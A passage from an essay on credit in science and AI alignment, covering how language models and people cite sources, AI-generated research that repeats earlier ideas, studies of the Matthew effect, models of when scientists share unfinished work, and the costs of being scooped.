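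People favor themselves and their co-authors in citations more than the models do. In the cases where Liu and colleagues could trace a connection, human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author 7 to 10 percent of the time, while no model did so more than 1.6 percent of the time. The lower rate is an improvement in some ways, but personal acquaintance also brings credit to people whose work is hardly known. Yudkowsky credited Minsky with the Riemann hypothesis example because he had heard the talk, and a model without access to such conversations would have had no basis for doing so.

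A preference for highly cited papers isn't the same as a preference for popularizers, since many originators wrote famous papers. None of these studies checked whether the suggested papers were the first to state the ideas. But there is at least one clear example of an AI system crediting someone who explained an idea instead of the people who introduced it. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted papers written entirely by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at a leading AI conference, with the organizers' cooperation. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that one of them passed peer review. The company then withdrew it, as planned. According to The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*, the researchers found that the system had occasionally made citation errors. It had credited a neural network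 based on LSTM, a design for processing sequences, to "Goodfellow (2016)" instead of Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced LSTM in 1997. Ian Goodfellow's 2016 book is a popular textbook, and a student who had learned about LSTM from it could have made the same mistake.

AI models still favor some papers over others when signs of fame are hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 120 real papers on training small AI models to imitate larger ones. They kept the titles and abstracts but made up the authors' names, shuffled the years and removed the journals and citation counts. Each of eleven models saw 30 randomly chosen papers at a time and could cite at most ten. The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3 and 30.2 percent of each model's citations, compared with 15.6 percent if the model had chosen at random.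 Even models from different companies mostly favored the same papers.

Eight experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their pooled choices were about as evenly spread as random ones. One person did 41 of the 53, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. The models may have recognized some of the papers from their titles and repeated the scientific community's existing preferences, or they may prefer a certain kind of abstract. Alemohammad and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The second would matter more for explainers, because models could then be crediting whoever describes an idea in the most citable way.

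AI agents that write whole papers may also cite less. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a 2026 report, describes two case studies in which agents investigated the same questions as two papers by human researchers. One agent-written paper had 36 references to the human paper's 69, and the other had 16 to the human paper's 52. Two papers are a very small sample, and a long reference list can be mostly padding. Still, a writer who cites less has fewer chances to name an originator, and will probably leave out lesser-known names first.

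### Ideas without a source

Sometimes a model presents an existing idea as new and names no source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for this in 50 research documents written by AI. Of these, 36 were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and 14 were examples that other researchers had published to show what their systems could do. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A score of 4 meant the document took a significant part of its method from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers to check the matches.

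After these checks, 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 percent, still had a score of 4 or 5. The figure rises to 36 percent if we include cases in which nobody could reach the earlier authors. One published example was a proposal to measure a language model's uncertainty using a "resonance graph". This was equivalent to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and co-authors, and the rest of the method matched too. Lin's group confirmed the match. Experts in an earlier study had seen the same proposal and hadn't noticed, probably because their task was to judge novelty, not to find a source. Anyone who searched for the new name would also have missed the older paper.

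Software often failed to trace a disguised idea to its source. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 papers, then tested whether detection tools could catch the copies. When they gave a language model both the copy and the original, it recognized about 89 percent of the pairs. When the model had to find the original through an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51 percent of the time and GPT-4o 69 percent. The commercial service Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 copies they received. Finding the earlier idea was much harder than judging whether two ideas were the same, and it is also the hard part for a human writer who wants to give proper credit.

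The 24 percent figure needs some caution. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also didn't run the same search on human proposals, so nobody knows whether people would do better. "Plagiarism" may also be the wrong word for some of the matches. A model trained on the earlier paper could reproduce its idea somewhat as people do in cryptomnesia, but it could also arrive at the same combination of familiar methods independently. The text alone doesn't show which happened. Either way, a researcher who carries out the proposal and publishes it will get credit that belongs to someone else.

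Other evaluations have been more favorable to the models. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts gave AI-written plans an average novelty score of 4 out of 5 in AI and in climate research, and 3.2 in chemistry and biotechnology. But nobody checked those plans for plagiarism, and the Lin case shows that experts can judge a plan novel even when its method has already been published.

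Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because it is easier to establish whether someone has already solved a problem. Volunteers keep a public register of AI work on the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 57 or 61 cases in the register where AI produced a result without significant human involvement and nobody had identified comparable earlier work. It counts another 24 or 25 where people found comparable work only afterwards. So about three in ten of the results that looked new when they appeared had a forerunner. The true share may be higher, since some forerunners are probably still undiscovered. These results are rediscoveries at least in the sense that nobody involved knew of the earlier work, though a model may have been trained on it.

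The same technology can also find lost sources. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the main online index hadn't marked as solved. People had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems listed there that others had already settled. An AI system solved problem 728 in early 2026. A volunteer known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly been first to solve, searched for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore treats the AI solution as the first, but concedes that an earlier one may exist.

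## How much extra credit does fame bring?

Carla may have found Ben's explainer, and cited it instead of Ana's post, because Ben wrote more clearly or because people already knew his name and read whatever he published. The alignment cases don't separate these explanations very well. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, both had a reputation and both wrote memorable texts. The difference matters to originators because they can learn to write more clearly but can't do much about being unknown.

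One way to separate the effect of fame from that of clarity is to compare how people treat the same work under a more famous and a less famous name. Researchers have come close to doing this several times, but they didn't also vary how clearly the work was written. Their results therefore show how much fame matters by itself, but not whether clarity matters more.

### Testimony from the winners

Merton quoted several laureates whom Zuckerman had interviewed. A chemist said that people who saw his name on a paper tended to remember it and forget the others. A laureate in medicine often left his name off joint work, because readers would otherwise assume the idea was his. Another laureate saw a drawback to this, because a student's paper might go unread without a famous name on it.

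One physicist told Zuckerman that early in his career, it irritated him when a famous physicist got all the credit for something they had each worked out. By the time of the interview, he thought he was probably getting credit for other people's ideas, because when he said something, people assumed he had thought of it, though he might only be repeating it. A famous popularizer could easily get credit for an idea in the same way, however well or badly they explained it.

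Scientists who feel cheated have a motive to blame someone else's fame, and they may overrate their own work. The laureates, however, were admitting that some of their credit belonged to other people. Merton called them "unwitting beneficiaries" and thought this made their testimony less suspect than a victim's. They may have enjoyed sounding modest, but their admission still deserves more weight than a complaint because it went against their own interest.

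Interviews can't measure the effect, though. No laureate could see how readers would have received the same paper without his name on it, and people remember striking injustices better than the many times when the right person got the credit. Some of the stories also have other explanations. One laureate told Zuckerman about a man who had an idea for an experiment but couldn't get anyone to do it. Three others eventually did it and won the Nobel Prize, while he became "a footnote". But they became famous by doing the experiment, so their fame can't explain why he didn't get the credit.

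In his 1988 paper, Merton accepted that we can only say fame brings extra credit if the contributions are about equally good, and he argued that joint work comes close to this. One of his examples was a pair of papers that R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published back to back in 1966. They had shared all the work and took turns as first author. Other researchers cited the paper with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the one with Hubby's name first about 310 times. The two men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect, because population geneticists already knew Lewontin and mostly didn't know Hubby. But Hubby's paper described a method, while Lewontin's reported what the method had revealed about natural populations, which may have been more useful to population geneticists.

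### Does new fame change the credit for old work?

A better test is to look at work that people finished before they became more famous. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research foundation, had appointed as investigators. The appointment brings money as well as prestige, and the money can make later research better. Azoulay and colleagues therefore concentrated on papers the scientists had published before their appointment, since neither the money nor the title could have improved those.

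For each paper, they looked for a match by one of 2,375 scientists who had won early-career prizes but had not received the appointment. The match had to come from the same journal and year, with about the same number of authors and a nearly identical citation record up to the year before the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 of 7,469 papers. If citations to a matched pair diverged afterward, the appointment was probably the reason.

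The appointment made little difference to citations for most papers. Average citations rose slightly in the first year after it, and then the gain shrank. Comparisons limited to papers that were at least two years old at the time showed no gain, although a separate regression found one for papers that were five years old. But papers from the year just before the appointment received 24 more citations over the next ten years than their twins, which averaged 68. That would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

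Among these recent papers, those in less prestigious journals gained about twice as much. The gain was also larger for papers on newer topics and for papers that drew on distant fields. Scientists who were less eminent when appointed gained more than those already highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think that readers use an author's reputation as a hint when the quality of the work is hard to judge. After a few years, readers have formed their own opinion of a paper, and the author's reputation adds little.

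The effect was largest for recent papers, but these had had a year or less to collect citations, so matching them on citation history was least informative. The selection committee may have recognized good papers before everyone else did. Azoulay and colleagues showed that elite scientists like those on the committee accounted for only a small part of the extra citations, but the committee may still have had good judgment. On the other hand, everyone in the comparison group had also won a prize, so the study measures what happens when well-known scientists become better known. An unknown person might gain more.

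Economists who publish in a leading journal for the first time do seem to gain credit beyond that paper. Doleac, Hengel and Mohnen (2025), in *The golden leap*, followed 3,897 economists and found that after their first paper in one of the field's five top journals, each of their earlier papers received one to three more citations a year. Women gained more than their male co-authors on the same top paper. This difference disappeared where readers probably already knew the earlier work, so women seem to have gained more because fewer people had noticed their work before. But citations rose even for work that readers probably knew, apparently because some people cite an author more once others think highly of that author, or find it more worthwhile to publish on the author's topic.

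Doleac and colleagues had no comparison group of economists who wrote an equally good paper but published it elsewhere. Their estimate therefore includes the effect of having written an important paper, which may give people good reasons to go back to the economist's earlier papers.

### Does fame get a new idea a hearing?

Popularizers usually present an idea to people who haven't met it before, so it matters even more how fame affects the reception of new work. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, found a natural experiment at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community of engineers that develops internet standards. Anyone could submit a proposal, and the staff announced each one by e-mail. Between 2000 and 2003, busy staff sometimes typed "et al." instead of listing all the authors. Whether they did depended mainly on how many proposals were arriving,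 which peaked just before meetings, and not on who the authors were.

Simcoe and Waguespack counted an author as high-status if they had ever chaired one of the organization's working groups. About 5.5 percent of the proposals that people submitted on their own initiative became official documents when no chair was among the authors and the e-mail listed everyone. Having a chair among the authors raised the chance by 10 percentage points if the e-mail showed the chair's name, but only by 3.4 points if "et al." hid it. This comparison accounts for the lower success rate of all proposals that arrived in the rush before a meeting. By this estimate, the visible name accounted for about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage. The abstract of the later published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, gives up to three-quarters.

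These effects are large, given that anyone who opened the proposal would see all the names on its first page. But the estimate depends on only 127 proposals with a hidden chair. When Simcoe and Waguespack also controlled for how many official documents the authors had already published, hiding a chair no longer made a difference by itself, while hiding authors with long publication records did. Readers may have been responding to evidence of experience, which isn't unreasonable.

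The advantage seems to have come from attention. The organization received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, and nobody could read them all carefully. Proposals came up on more of its mailing lists when a chair's name was visible. A chair's name made no difference to the working groups' own proposals, which the groups had often commissioned and people were going to read anyway.

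But fame can also influence people who have read the whole text. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, invited about 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by two members of their own team, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so the reviewers couldn't be reacting to a difference in affiliation. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

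The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper before they saw any name. Of those who then saw Inoua's name, 65 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 23 percent of those who saw Smith's. Ten percent wanted to accept Inoua's version outright or with minor revisions, compared with 59 percent for Smith's. Compared with reviewers who saw no name, those who saw Smith's were also more likely to agree that the information in the paper was new, and those who saw Inoua's were less likely. This result is probably the most relevant to credit, because it suggests that a famous name can make the same idea look more original.

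This was only one manuscript with one pair of authors, and few pairs of colleagues are so unequal in reputation. Reviewers may also have inferred the authors' nationality or ethnicity from their names, which could have hurt Inoua regardless of his reputation. That objection applies less to the gap between Smith's version and the anonymous one.

In another part of the experiment, Huber and colleagues put the name in the invitation. About 39 percent of those who answered agreed to review the paper if they saw Smith's name, and about 29 percent if they saw Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name before agreeing were milder than those who learned it afterward. When the name was in the invitation, his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage still was. Forum readers also choose what to read knowing who wrote it, so this version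 probably resembles a forum more closely. It suggests that an unknown writer's main problem there is getting people to start reading, while a famous writer attracts more readers and is also judged more favorably by them.

Studies of prestige in peer review don't all find such large effects. One example is *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* (2021). *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* (2022), a study of computer systems conferences, reports that controlled experiments are scarce and can reach incompatible conclusions. More recently, a team led by Tim Pleskac compared anonymous and named review at one conference. According to UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), they found no simple answer to whether hiding names makes review fairer.

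AI reviewers may not solve the problem. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models review papers with randomly assigned author identities. The models rejected identical papers more often when the authors supposedly came from less prestigious institutions. Like the 2021 study of abstracts, this one tested the effect of institutional reputation, which could matter more or less than personal fame.

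### "Shut up and calculate"

The physicist David Mermin describes a case in which a famous person, unlike those in the studies so far, apparently got credit without doing any of the work. In a 1989 magazine column, Mermin summed up the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional view of what quantum mechanics means, as "Shut up and calculate!" Fifteen years later, having forgotten the column, he came across a paper that called the phrase a famous dictum of Richard Feynman's. When he found his old column, he feared he had stolen the line.

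In *Could Feynman Have Said This?*, Mermin (2004) describes searching the web for Feynman's original statement. About a dozen pages credited Feynman with the phrase, but none gave a source, and no page credited Mermin. He suspected that people look for the author of a saying only among the famous, and that Feynman was the only great physicist irreverent enough to have said it. He asked readers for evidence to the contrary and got more than 40 e-mails, but none contained any. In 2015 he told the website Today in Science History that he had concluded Feynman never said it, though "it's hard to prove a negative."

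If Mermin is right, Feynman can't have earned the credit by explaining the idea more clearly, because he didn't explain it. His fame wasn't quite enough either, since nobody seems to have considered Einstein or Bohr a likely source. The phrase also had to sound like something Feynman would say. In alignment, people might similarly credit a warning about AI to whichever well-known writer they associate with that kind of warning.

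In a reply to readers, *Misattribution and the Matthew Effect* (2005), Mermin argued that the effect occurs only when one possible source is "overwhelmingly more distinguished than any other." He thought that Feynman and Mermin met this condition but Matthew and Mark didn't. Merton had required only unequal rank. The studies of citations and peer review make Mermin's condition look too strict, since Azoulay and colleagues found some effect even among scientists who were all fairly eminent. The effect seems more likely to grow with the difference in fame than to appear only when the difference is overwhelming.

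Mermin also judged distinction by field. When some readers suggested that the chemists Louis and Mary Fieser had named the Matthew effect before Merton did, Mermin replied that the Fiesers were the more distinguished chemists, but that Merton was the more distinguished sociologist and the effect belongs to sociology. He later reported in *Proper Citation of the Matthew Effect* (2005) that the Fiesers had not named the effect and had only quoted the Bible verse in a footnote about a chemical reaction. His point about fields still holds, because a person can be famous to one group of readers and unknown to another.

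### Fame in a small field

This point may help explain the history of the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't meet Mermin's condition among everyone who has heard of the idea, but academic readers were more likely to know Bostrom, while LessWrong users knew Yudkowsky very well. Credit roughly followed these reputations, and Bostrom kept it longer outside LessWrong. The palimpsestic syndrome explains the pattern just as well, since academics had mostly read Bostrom's version and LessWrong users had more chances to read Yudkowsky's.

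The word "corrigibility" also fits the fame explanation, because Miles was much less known in 2014 than the researchers who adopted his suggestion. Several other alignment cases don't fit it. Von Neumann was far more eminent than Good, but people credit Good with the intelligence explosion. Minsky was more famous than Omohundro, and in 2019 Yudkowsky was better known among alignment researchers than Hubinger. In each case the less famous person wrote the fuller argument or the more usable definition, and got most of the credit. These cases are too few and too carefully chosen to show how often a clearer writer gets more credit than a more famous one, but they show that it sometimes happens.

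None of the studies of reputation covers alignment, so applying them to the field involves some guesswork. Azoulay and colleagues found the largest gains for work that was new, drew on several fields and lacked the endorsement of a leading journal, and many alignment forum posts fit that description. The internet engineers are perhaps the closest comparison, since they also posted technical proposals publicly for anyone to discuss. Their experience suggests that a known name would help a post get its first readers. But alignment is small enough that many researchers know each other's work directly, and they argue at length about the ideas they consider important. Fame probably matters less for those ideas, as it did for proposals the engineers had commissioned.

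Some popularizers became famous by explaining things. Miles did so with his videos, and many readers first came across Yudkowsky through the Sequences. Because their early explanations brought them much of their fame, judging by their reputations today could overstate how much fame helped those explanations. A fair test would use an author's reputation when the explainer appeared. If the results from biomedicine carry over, later fame adds little to the credit for work that is a few years old. Most of the credit for an explainer that made its author famous would then come from something else, and clear writing is a likely source. The author's next explainer would benefit from that fame from the start.

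## Does fear of losing credit keep people from writing explainers?

Ben explained Ana's idea, and Carla cited him for it. Ana might have received that citation if Ben had written nothing. Researchers who have seen this may be less willing to explain their ideas or help others explain them. But "fear of losing credit" can mean at least three things, each of which would affect people's behavior differently.

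An originator may fear replacement, meaning that people will cite someone else's explainer instead of the originator's own paper. If Ana originated an idea and Ben wants to explain it, this fear would give her little reason to answer his questions or check his draft. It would also give her a good reason to write an explainer before he does. Fear of replacement could therefore lead to more explainers, and it wouldn't stop Ben from writing one unless he worried about Ana's credit as well as his own.

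A researcher with unfinished work may fear that someone else will publish the same result first. An early explainer would show rivals what to work on and how to start. A researcher with this fear would say little in public until the paper was out and then explain it freely.

Ben may fear that if he writes about other people's ideas, readers will conclude that he has none of his own or that he is trying to claim theirs. He would have this worry however long ago Ana published, so he might never write the explainer. Or he might write it but add a twist and a new name to make it look more original, which would make misattribution more likely.

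These fears are hard to tell apart by looking at who writes explainers and when. Unwritten explainers leave no record, and most people who don't write one probably just have other things to do.

### Owning an idea by giving it away

Nobody can credit scientists for a finding they keep secret. In his 1988 paper, Merton drew a paradox from this: scientists make a finding their own by giving it away. Unlike landowners, who lose their land when they give it away, scientists come to own a finding in their colleagues' eyes by publishing it for anyone to use. In return, the people who use it are supposed to name them.

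Merton and Zuckerman traced this bargain to Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's *Transactions* in the seventeenth century. Many researchers at the time kept their findings secret for long periods, and Oldenburg persuaded them to publish by offering them recognition as the discoverers. Merton thought scientists care so much about priority because recognition is their only property right in their discoveries. On his account, leaving out a citation withholds recognition that the discoverer is due.

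This gives originators a reason to explain their ideas early and clearly, since a dated public text is good evidence of who had the idea. But it works only if the people who use an idea credit its originator, and Carla credited Ben instead of Ana. Merton's paradox also gives Ben no reason to write, because the idea he gives away is Ana's.

### When does it pay to share unfinished work?

Merton's bargain is most attractive when the work is finished, because publishing an idea that the originator still hopes to develop also helps competitors. In 1958 Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes figured out how a laser would work and intended to build one. Boyer (2013) recounts in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* that they published the theory and applied for a patent, which soon made them famous. The patent office refused a similar application that another scientist, Gould, filed a few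 months later. But their paper set off a race among American laboratories and gave competitors crucial help, and in May 1960 Theodore Maiman built the first working laser. Boyer thinks publication was good for science, but finds it hard to tell whether it was good for Schawlow and Townes.

Boyer built a mathematical model of this choice, and Heesen (2017) generalized it in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*. ("Communism" is Merton's word for the norm that scientists share their findings.) In Heesen's model, competing scientists have to complete the stages of a project in order. Whoever completes a stage can publish it and take the credit, but then everyone can start on the next stage. A scientist can instead hide the result and use the head start to try to claim credit for several stages at once, but a rival may catch up and publish the hidden stage first.

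Suppose a project has two stages worth 16 units of credit each, and Ana and an equally fast rival are working on it. Ana completes the first stage before her rival does. If she publishes, she gets 16 units and has an even chance of getting the other 16, so she can expect 24. If she hides the result, she gets all 32 units if she completes the second stage before her rival completes the first. When both stages take equally long on average, the chance of that is one half. If the rival catches up and publishes, Ana still has an even chance of getting the last 16 units, which is worth 8. Hiding is therefore worth

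½ × 32 + ½ × 8 = 20

and Ana should publish. But suppose the second stage goes three times as fast as the first. Ana now has three chances in four of finishing before her rival catches up, so hiding is worth

¾ × 32 + ¼ × 8 = 26

and she should keep quiet. Her rival will reason the same way. In Heesen's example with these numbers, both scientists hide their results and each can expect 16 units from the whole project. They would have expected the same if both had published, and other researchers would have learned the first result sooner.

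Heesen proves that scientists who want as much credit as possible will publish every stage if, for each scientist and for every earlier stage j and later stage k,

c_j × λ_j ≥ c_k × λ_k

Here c is the credit for a stage and λ is the speed at which the scientist completes it. In other words, early stages must earn at least as much credit per unit of time as later ones. The result holds for any number of scientists and stages, even when some scientists are much faster than others.

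The philosopher Michael Strevens had argued that sharing results before a discovery is complete resembles a prisoner's dilemma, with secrecy as the betrayal, so scientists need a norm that makes them share. Heesen replies that credit for intermediate results can often get scientists to share without such a norm. He concedes that the person who puts everything together may get a relatively large share of the credit, and that his result covers only work substantial enough to publish, which may not include a half-formed idea in a forum post.

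Some of the alignment cases suggest that the early stages of an idea do earn too little credit. Researchers cite the 2019 paper that defined inner alignment much more readily than the earlier informal accounts of the same problem. A forum post, *the balto togo theory of scientific development*, compares this kind of credit to the 1925 sled dog relay that carried medicine to Nome, Alaska. Balto led the last and easiest leg and got a statue in New York, while Togo led his team much farther and over the hardest terrain. The post raises the possibility that Alfred Wegener, remembered for continental drift, was a Balto too, since he wasn't the first to have the idea and hadn't gathered the evidence for it. A collaborator of the post's author took the opposite view, that getting people to consider an unproven idea is the hard part and formalizing it later is the easy last leg.

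The collaborator's objection matters for Heesen's condition, which depends on difficulty as well as credit. A precise definition can earn more credit than the original idea without giving anyone a reason to hide the idea, as long as the definition takes much longer to produce. But if someone else could produce the definition quickly once the idea has been explained, the originator has good reason to wait before explaining it.

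AI may be making the last stage quicker. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in September that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project reaches its potential. He worried that mathematicians may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". In Heesen's terms, λ has risen for the final stage, so mathematicians benefit from hiding promising directions unless their field starts giving less credit for solving a problem and more for finding it. Alignment researchers probably face the same risk when someone can turn their idea directly into an experiment. Ideas without a checkable answer are harder to give to an AI to solve, so their originators may have less to fear.

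Companies racing to build advanced AI have another reason to hide their work, because most of the profit comes at the end of the race. A forum writer applied Heesen's and Strevens's models to such companies and tentatively concluded that they won't share everything by default but could agree to share safety research, since sharing it is less likely to change who wins.

### What does it cost to be scooped?

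The models leave open how much the loser of a race loses. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein could therefore find teams that had finished the same work without knowing about each other. They identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which at least two teams had deposited the same or a very similar structure before the winner's became public. About 5 percent of all projects were in such a race.

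In one of these races, a team in Leiden collected its data seven months before a team in Irvine, California, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week earlier. Irvine's structure also became public two months before Leiden's. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a more specialized journal and received 39.

On average, scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners. The loser thus got 44 percent of the pair's citations, whereas in economists' models of such races the winner often gets everything. Scooped projects were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published at all, but nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The winners weren't chosen at random, but Hill and Stein found the outcomes hard to predict from what they knew about the teams, and they controlled for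 differences between the teams.

Most of the loss seems to come from editors and reviewers, who prefer new results. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped paper had 16 percent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 percent once Hill and Stein accounted for which journals had published them. Forums don't have editors who turn away second versions, so this part of the penalty may not apply there, though it could apply to alignment researchers who want to publish at conferences.

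Timing also mattered. Papers whose structures became public within about a month of each other did equally well, but a scooped paper that came out about eight months later had roughly half the winner's citations. Some of the scooped teams may have chosen to delay, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

A lab's reputation affected its share of the citations more than being first did. Hill and Stein divided the labs into a more prominent and a less prominent half by predicted citations. When a high-reputation lab scooped a low-reputation one, it got 65 percent of the pair's citations. When a low-reputation lab scooped a high-reputation one, it got only 46 percent, less than the lab it had beaten. Between evenly matched labs, the winner got about 55 percent. The structures were of similar quality on the measures available, so this looks like the Matthew effect. Being scooped also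 harmed beginners' careers more than veterans'. Scooped beginners' later work received 34 percent fewer citations than that of beginners on winning teams, while the difference for veterans was 16 percent.

Established researchers therefore risk less by explaining unfinished work. The mathematician William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal, recalled that early in his career he proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other people left the subject. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on explaining his way of thinking and was slow to publish proofs, which let others get credit for proofs of their own. He thought this had been good for mathematics but hadn't maximized his own credit, and he acknowledged that he didn't need much more.

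Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists about an imaginary project that was very promising and ready to submit. The respondents expected far worse than the database shows:

| | Average estimate in the survey | All projects in the data | Projects most like the imaginary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a scoop before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after a scoop | 67% | 85% | 98% |
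| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

If we multiply the respondents' average estimates of the chance of a scoop and the citations lost to one, we get an expected loss of about 16 percent of a paper's citations. The figure for the most similar real projects is about 1 percent. Some of the gap may come from different ideas of what counts as a scoop, since a biologist could feel scooped by a related paper that the database wouldn't match. But the gap is large, and Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) quotes Hill as saying, "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they’re probably not." Low-reputation scientists, who do fare worse when scooped, expected to lose slightly more citations than high-reputation ones did, 61 percent against 57.5.

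Of the three fears, this study bears mainly on the fear of being scooped, but the losing teams had finished their work and hadn't taught the winners anything. Someone who explains an unfinished idea makes a scoop more likely and may end up with no paper at all. Hill and Stein found a somewhat larger citation gap, 28 percent, when the losing team had collected data but not yet deposited a structure. These teams took about 1.4 years longer to publish than those scooped after depositing, and they tended to add more structures or more analysis of what the protein does. The 28 percent gap may be too low for typical projects, since it leaves out teams that gave up. On the other hand, a rival who learned the idea from an explainer has a reason to cite it, whereas the winners in structural biology had nothing from the losing teams to cite.

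The field is also unusual in that its questions have one right answer, so a second paper adds less than it would in a subject where different methods lead to different conclusions. About 80 percent of the surveyed biologists rarely or never share findings before journal publication, which would be unusual on an alignment forum.

The results have little to do with fear of replacement, because both teams in a race report original work, while an explainer presents no new findings. They have even less to do with fear of looking derivative, because the losing teams did their own work and nobody accused them of writing about someone else's.

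### A smaller share of more credit

An originator who fears replacement may be thinking about the share of people who give them credit and forgetting the number. Suppose that 100 people know an idea and all of them credit the originator. Someone writes an explainer that brings the idea to 900 new readers, of whom 20 percent credit the originator. Of the first 100 people, 30 switch to crediting the explainer's writer. The number who now credit the originator is

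70 + 0.2 × 900 = 250

In this invented example, the originator's share of the credit falls from 100 percent to 25 percent, but the number of people crediting them rises from 100 to 250. The originator gains as long as more than 30 of the new readers, or about one in thirty, credit them. An explainer that does a poor job of crediting the originator can still make them better known, provided it reaches enough people who wouldn't otherwise have heard of the idea.

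Whether Ana should be pleased with this depends on what she wants the credit for. If she wants collaborators or readers for her next paper, it is better to have 250 people credit her than 100. If she and Ben apply for the same job, how she compares with him may matter more, and as many as 750 people could now think the idea was his. She may also know the 30 people who switched, and never meet most of the 180 new readers who credit her.

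The example also counts every reader equally. Suppose instead that the first 100 people are specialists who cite papers and hire researchers, and that credit from one of them is worth as much as credit from ten of the new readers. The originator starts with 1,000 units of credit and ends with

70 × 10 + 180 = 880

which is a loss. Academic reviews are probably closer to this case, since their readers are mostly researchers, and papers tend to lose citations after a review covers them. Fear of replacement is therefore more reasonable when an explainer is for people in the field than when it is for newcomers. Nobody has measured how many readers switch or how many new ones credit the originator, so these figures can only show what the answer depends on.

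### Writing about someone else's idea

There is less evidence about the fear of looking derivative, but one relevant case comes from mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He had already left academia and knew he wouldn't have time to write out the proof. He hoped a young mathematician would do it someday, and that the theorem might even carry his name. He now thinks that claiming the result "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

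Bessis is guessing at other people's motives, and they may not have noticed the slide. A missing proof also isn't quite the same as a missing explainer. But if he is right, publishing an unfinished idea left too little credit for anyone who might have finished the work, rather than helping a rival take the credit. Someone considering writing an explainer of a famous researcher's idea could be put off for the same reason.

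Early-career researchers have the most reason to worry about losing credit, because they have to show employers that they can do original work. In an online discussion, a newcomer to AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI, said they had dropped a project after a similar paper appeared. They had done only preparatory work and thought their contribution would no longer be distinct enough. They asked someone reviewing applications for research jobs in the field whether including work with too little rigor or novelty could hurt an application. The reviewer answered maybe for rigor, but probably not for novelty. The reviewer also wouldn't much mind if someone else had released similar work at the same time, as long as the applicant's project made some new contribution and showed no sign of plagiarism.

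This is the view of one reviewer in a neighboring field, who was talking about research projects, not explainers. Still, it suggests that applicants may be too pessimistic about unoriginal work, as the biologists were about being scooped. But an explainer that hardly hurts an application may also do little to help it, and the time spent writing it could have gone into a paper, which has more to do with the rewards for explaining than with fear.

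### What people around alignment say

No study seems to have measured any of these fears among alignment researchers, and first-hand statements are rare. The clearest is a comment beneath *the balto togo theory of scientific development*. The commenter wrote that they were often "mildly reluctant" to talk about early ideas, in case other people finished them properly and got the credit. They thought such reluctance slows down a whole research community, but said they usually shared their ideas anyway, especially those they didn't plan to finish.

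That is a fear of being scooped, and the commenter says it seldom stops them from publishing. This roughly fits Heesen's model, in which someone who doesn't intend to complete the later stages loses nothing by publishing the first. The commenter doesn't say whether they work on alignment, and people who keep quiet out of fear are unlikely to announce it in public, so the comment can't show how common the fear is or how often it stops anyone.

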